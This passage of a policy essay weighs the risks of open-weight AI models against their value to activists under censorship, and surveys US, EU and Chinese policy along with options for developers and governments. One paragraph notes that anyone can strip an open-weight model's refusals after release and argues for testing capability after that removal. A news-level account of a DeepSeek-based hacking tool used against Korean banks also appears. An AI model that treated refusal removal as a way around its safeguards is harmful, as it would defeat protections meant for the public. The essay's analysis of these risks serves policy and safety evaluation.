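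In 2024, NTIA found that no existing model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That finding is now out of date, because Anthropic has since judged that several of its models could help meaningfully with chemical or biological weapons. The lag between closed and open models has also shortened. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, compared with about half a year in 2026. Anyone who accepted NTIA's reasoning in 2024 has good reason to repeat the study now.

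Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want developers to release models in tiers. Most models could remain open to everyone. More dangerous ones would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data, or stay in sandboxes where researchers can work with a model without getting its weights. Government institutes would develop the tests for assigning models to tiers. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

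This is the most careful of the proposals, but its middle tiers suit scientists much better than activists. A dissident can't easily prove who she is, and she may not want to work in a sandbox someone else runs. For her needs to count, the developer has to consider them before deciding where the fully open tier ends.

Open weights have strong commercial backing. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter asking policymakers to address genuine risks with targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. According to Slater, the signatories argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition, improve security and give users more control. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed days later, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that hadn't. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*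 argues for a safe harbor, which would protect developers from certain penalties if they meet set conditions.

Few of the groups that want stricter rules ask for an outright ban on open weights. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute in asking the Senate for binding safety standards and independent testing of advanced models. Their letter doesn't mention open weights. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, though Masnick argues that the limits it favours would remove what makes open-weight models good.

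The two camps might therefore agree on mandatory tests but disagree about what to test. If an official checks only whether a model refuses dangerous requests, an open-weight model can pass and someone can remove its refusals the next day. If the official requires that nobody can remove them, no open-weight model will pass, however harmless. It would be better to test what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals. A small model with no knowledge of virology could pass that test, and a highly capable one might not.

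### What governments are doing

No major government bans open-weight models, and the American government has been sending mixed signals. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), telling officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which puts the responsibility on the user. Yet ten days later the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, so developers have reason to doubt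 that the scheme is purely voluntary.

The order mentions neither open weights nor people living under censorship. Thirty days of testing may be the government's last useful opportunity to raise a concern about an open-weight model, whereas with a hosted model, testing can reveal problems early and the company can still fix them later.

Congress has paid more attention to who makes the models. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee compare these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and later cost Congress $5 billion to remove. They found that American businesses like Chinese models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Smalley (2026) reports in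 *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to start an American open-weight initiative.

The report also describes how, in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the public accounts are right, this is a rare case that connects a model with published weights to identifiable victims. But it isn't clear whether the attacker ran the model privately or used DeepSeek's own service, or whether an older tool would have worked just as well.

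The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation into where Chinese AI models come from, how developers trained them and how companies acquire them. None of its five findings is about people living under censorship. Dissidents could still benefit by accident, because a good American open-weight model would probably refuse fewer political questions about China than the Chinese ones do, and it would give activists an alternative if China stopped publishing its models. A separate bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

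Three other bills would regulate the most advanced models much more strictly. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Main requirement | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
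| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside the companies |

None of these bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect. Open-weight models from China could improve a good deal in that time. Hashim and colleagues discuss the bills only in terms of dangerous models and mention no benefit to activists. Approval before release would suit open weights better than rules about monitoring users, because developers of open models can still comply with it. But officials will be blamed if a model they approved causes a disaster, and not if they rejected a model that might have prevented an arrest in Minsk. A regulator with no duty to consider benefits to activists will therefore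 probably reject too many models.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements because open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The accompanying code of practice acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing it. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on telling users about the risks. The Act mentions the harm a dangerous model could do to fundamental rights, but it has no rule for weighing the rights a model could protect.

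China's decisions may matter most, since its companies publish many of the best open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported in October 2026 that China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. If the final rules keep these provisions, activists will continue to get new Chinese models; otherwise, the supply could shrink regardless of US policy. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Chinese officials want open-source AI with "international influence", but they are unlikely to count help for dissidents as a benefit.

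The clearest example of a government counting that benefit is older than any of these policies. For years, Congress has paid for tools that help people in repressive countries reach the open internet. It does this through the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that has supported Tor and Psiphon and has typically received around $40 million a year. But this support isn't secure. In March 2025, the Trump administration tried to cancel the fund's grant, and the fund sued.

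### What a developer can choose

A developer can decide separately what to release, when to release it and who should get it.

The activists with the fewest alternatives need a model that runs on a laptop, works in their own language and answers political questions honestly. A developer can publish a model like that and keep its largest one closed. These activists would lose little, because they couldn't run the large one anyway. The developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data. It can also train the model to help with protest flyers, so that fewer activists need a version without refusals. Developers should decide separately whether to release image and video generators, and apply a much stricter standard.

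Before releasing a model for anyone to download, a developer can offer it as a hosted service and watch how people misuse it. If criminals find a dangerous use that the tests missed, the developer can still withdraw the model. The delay can also give software makers time to fix the flaws that the model finds. The developer should publish in advance what it needs to learn, and end the delay once it has learned it, so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

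If a model is too dangerous to publish, its developer can offer activists hosted access through an encrypted service or human rights groups. Giving the weights to a few approved people instead would risk a leak and leave all other activists without access.

Before deciding whether to publish a model, a developer could ask a few exiled activists which tasks they can't do with existing models. This would take a few weeks and cost little compared with training a model. If the activists can't name any, the benefit to dissidents is not a good reason to publish. But they might name a gap that safety tests wouldn't reveal, such as the lack of a small model that works in Burmese.

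### What a government can choose

Governments have more options than developers, and most of them don't involve bans. They can require developers to test models for the worst dangers before release and publish the results. They can require companies that sell DNA to check their orders, which would also protect people from misuse of closed and foreign models. They can pursue people who use AI for fraud and websites that host tools for making child abuse images.

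They can also reduce the number of activists who depend on open weights. Giving 1,000 activists access to an encrypted service such as Maple would cost less than 1% of what the Open Technology Fund has typically received. The fund's existing tools could help those activists reach the service when their government blocks it. In the worked example, an effective programme might cut the number of activists with no substitute for open weights from 500 to 100. That would weaken the case for releasing a dangerous model and leave the activists better off.

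If governments restrict open weights first and promise to fund alternatives later, activists may spend years with neither. A law could require governments, before they restrict a model, to identify who would lose access, name a replacement and check that it works from inside a censored country.
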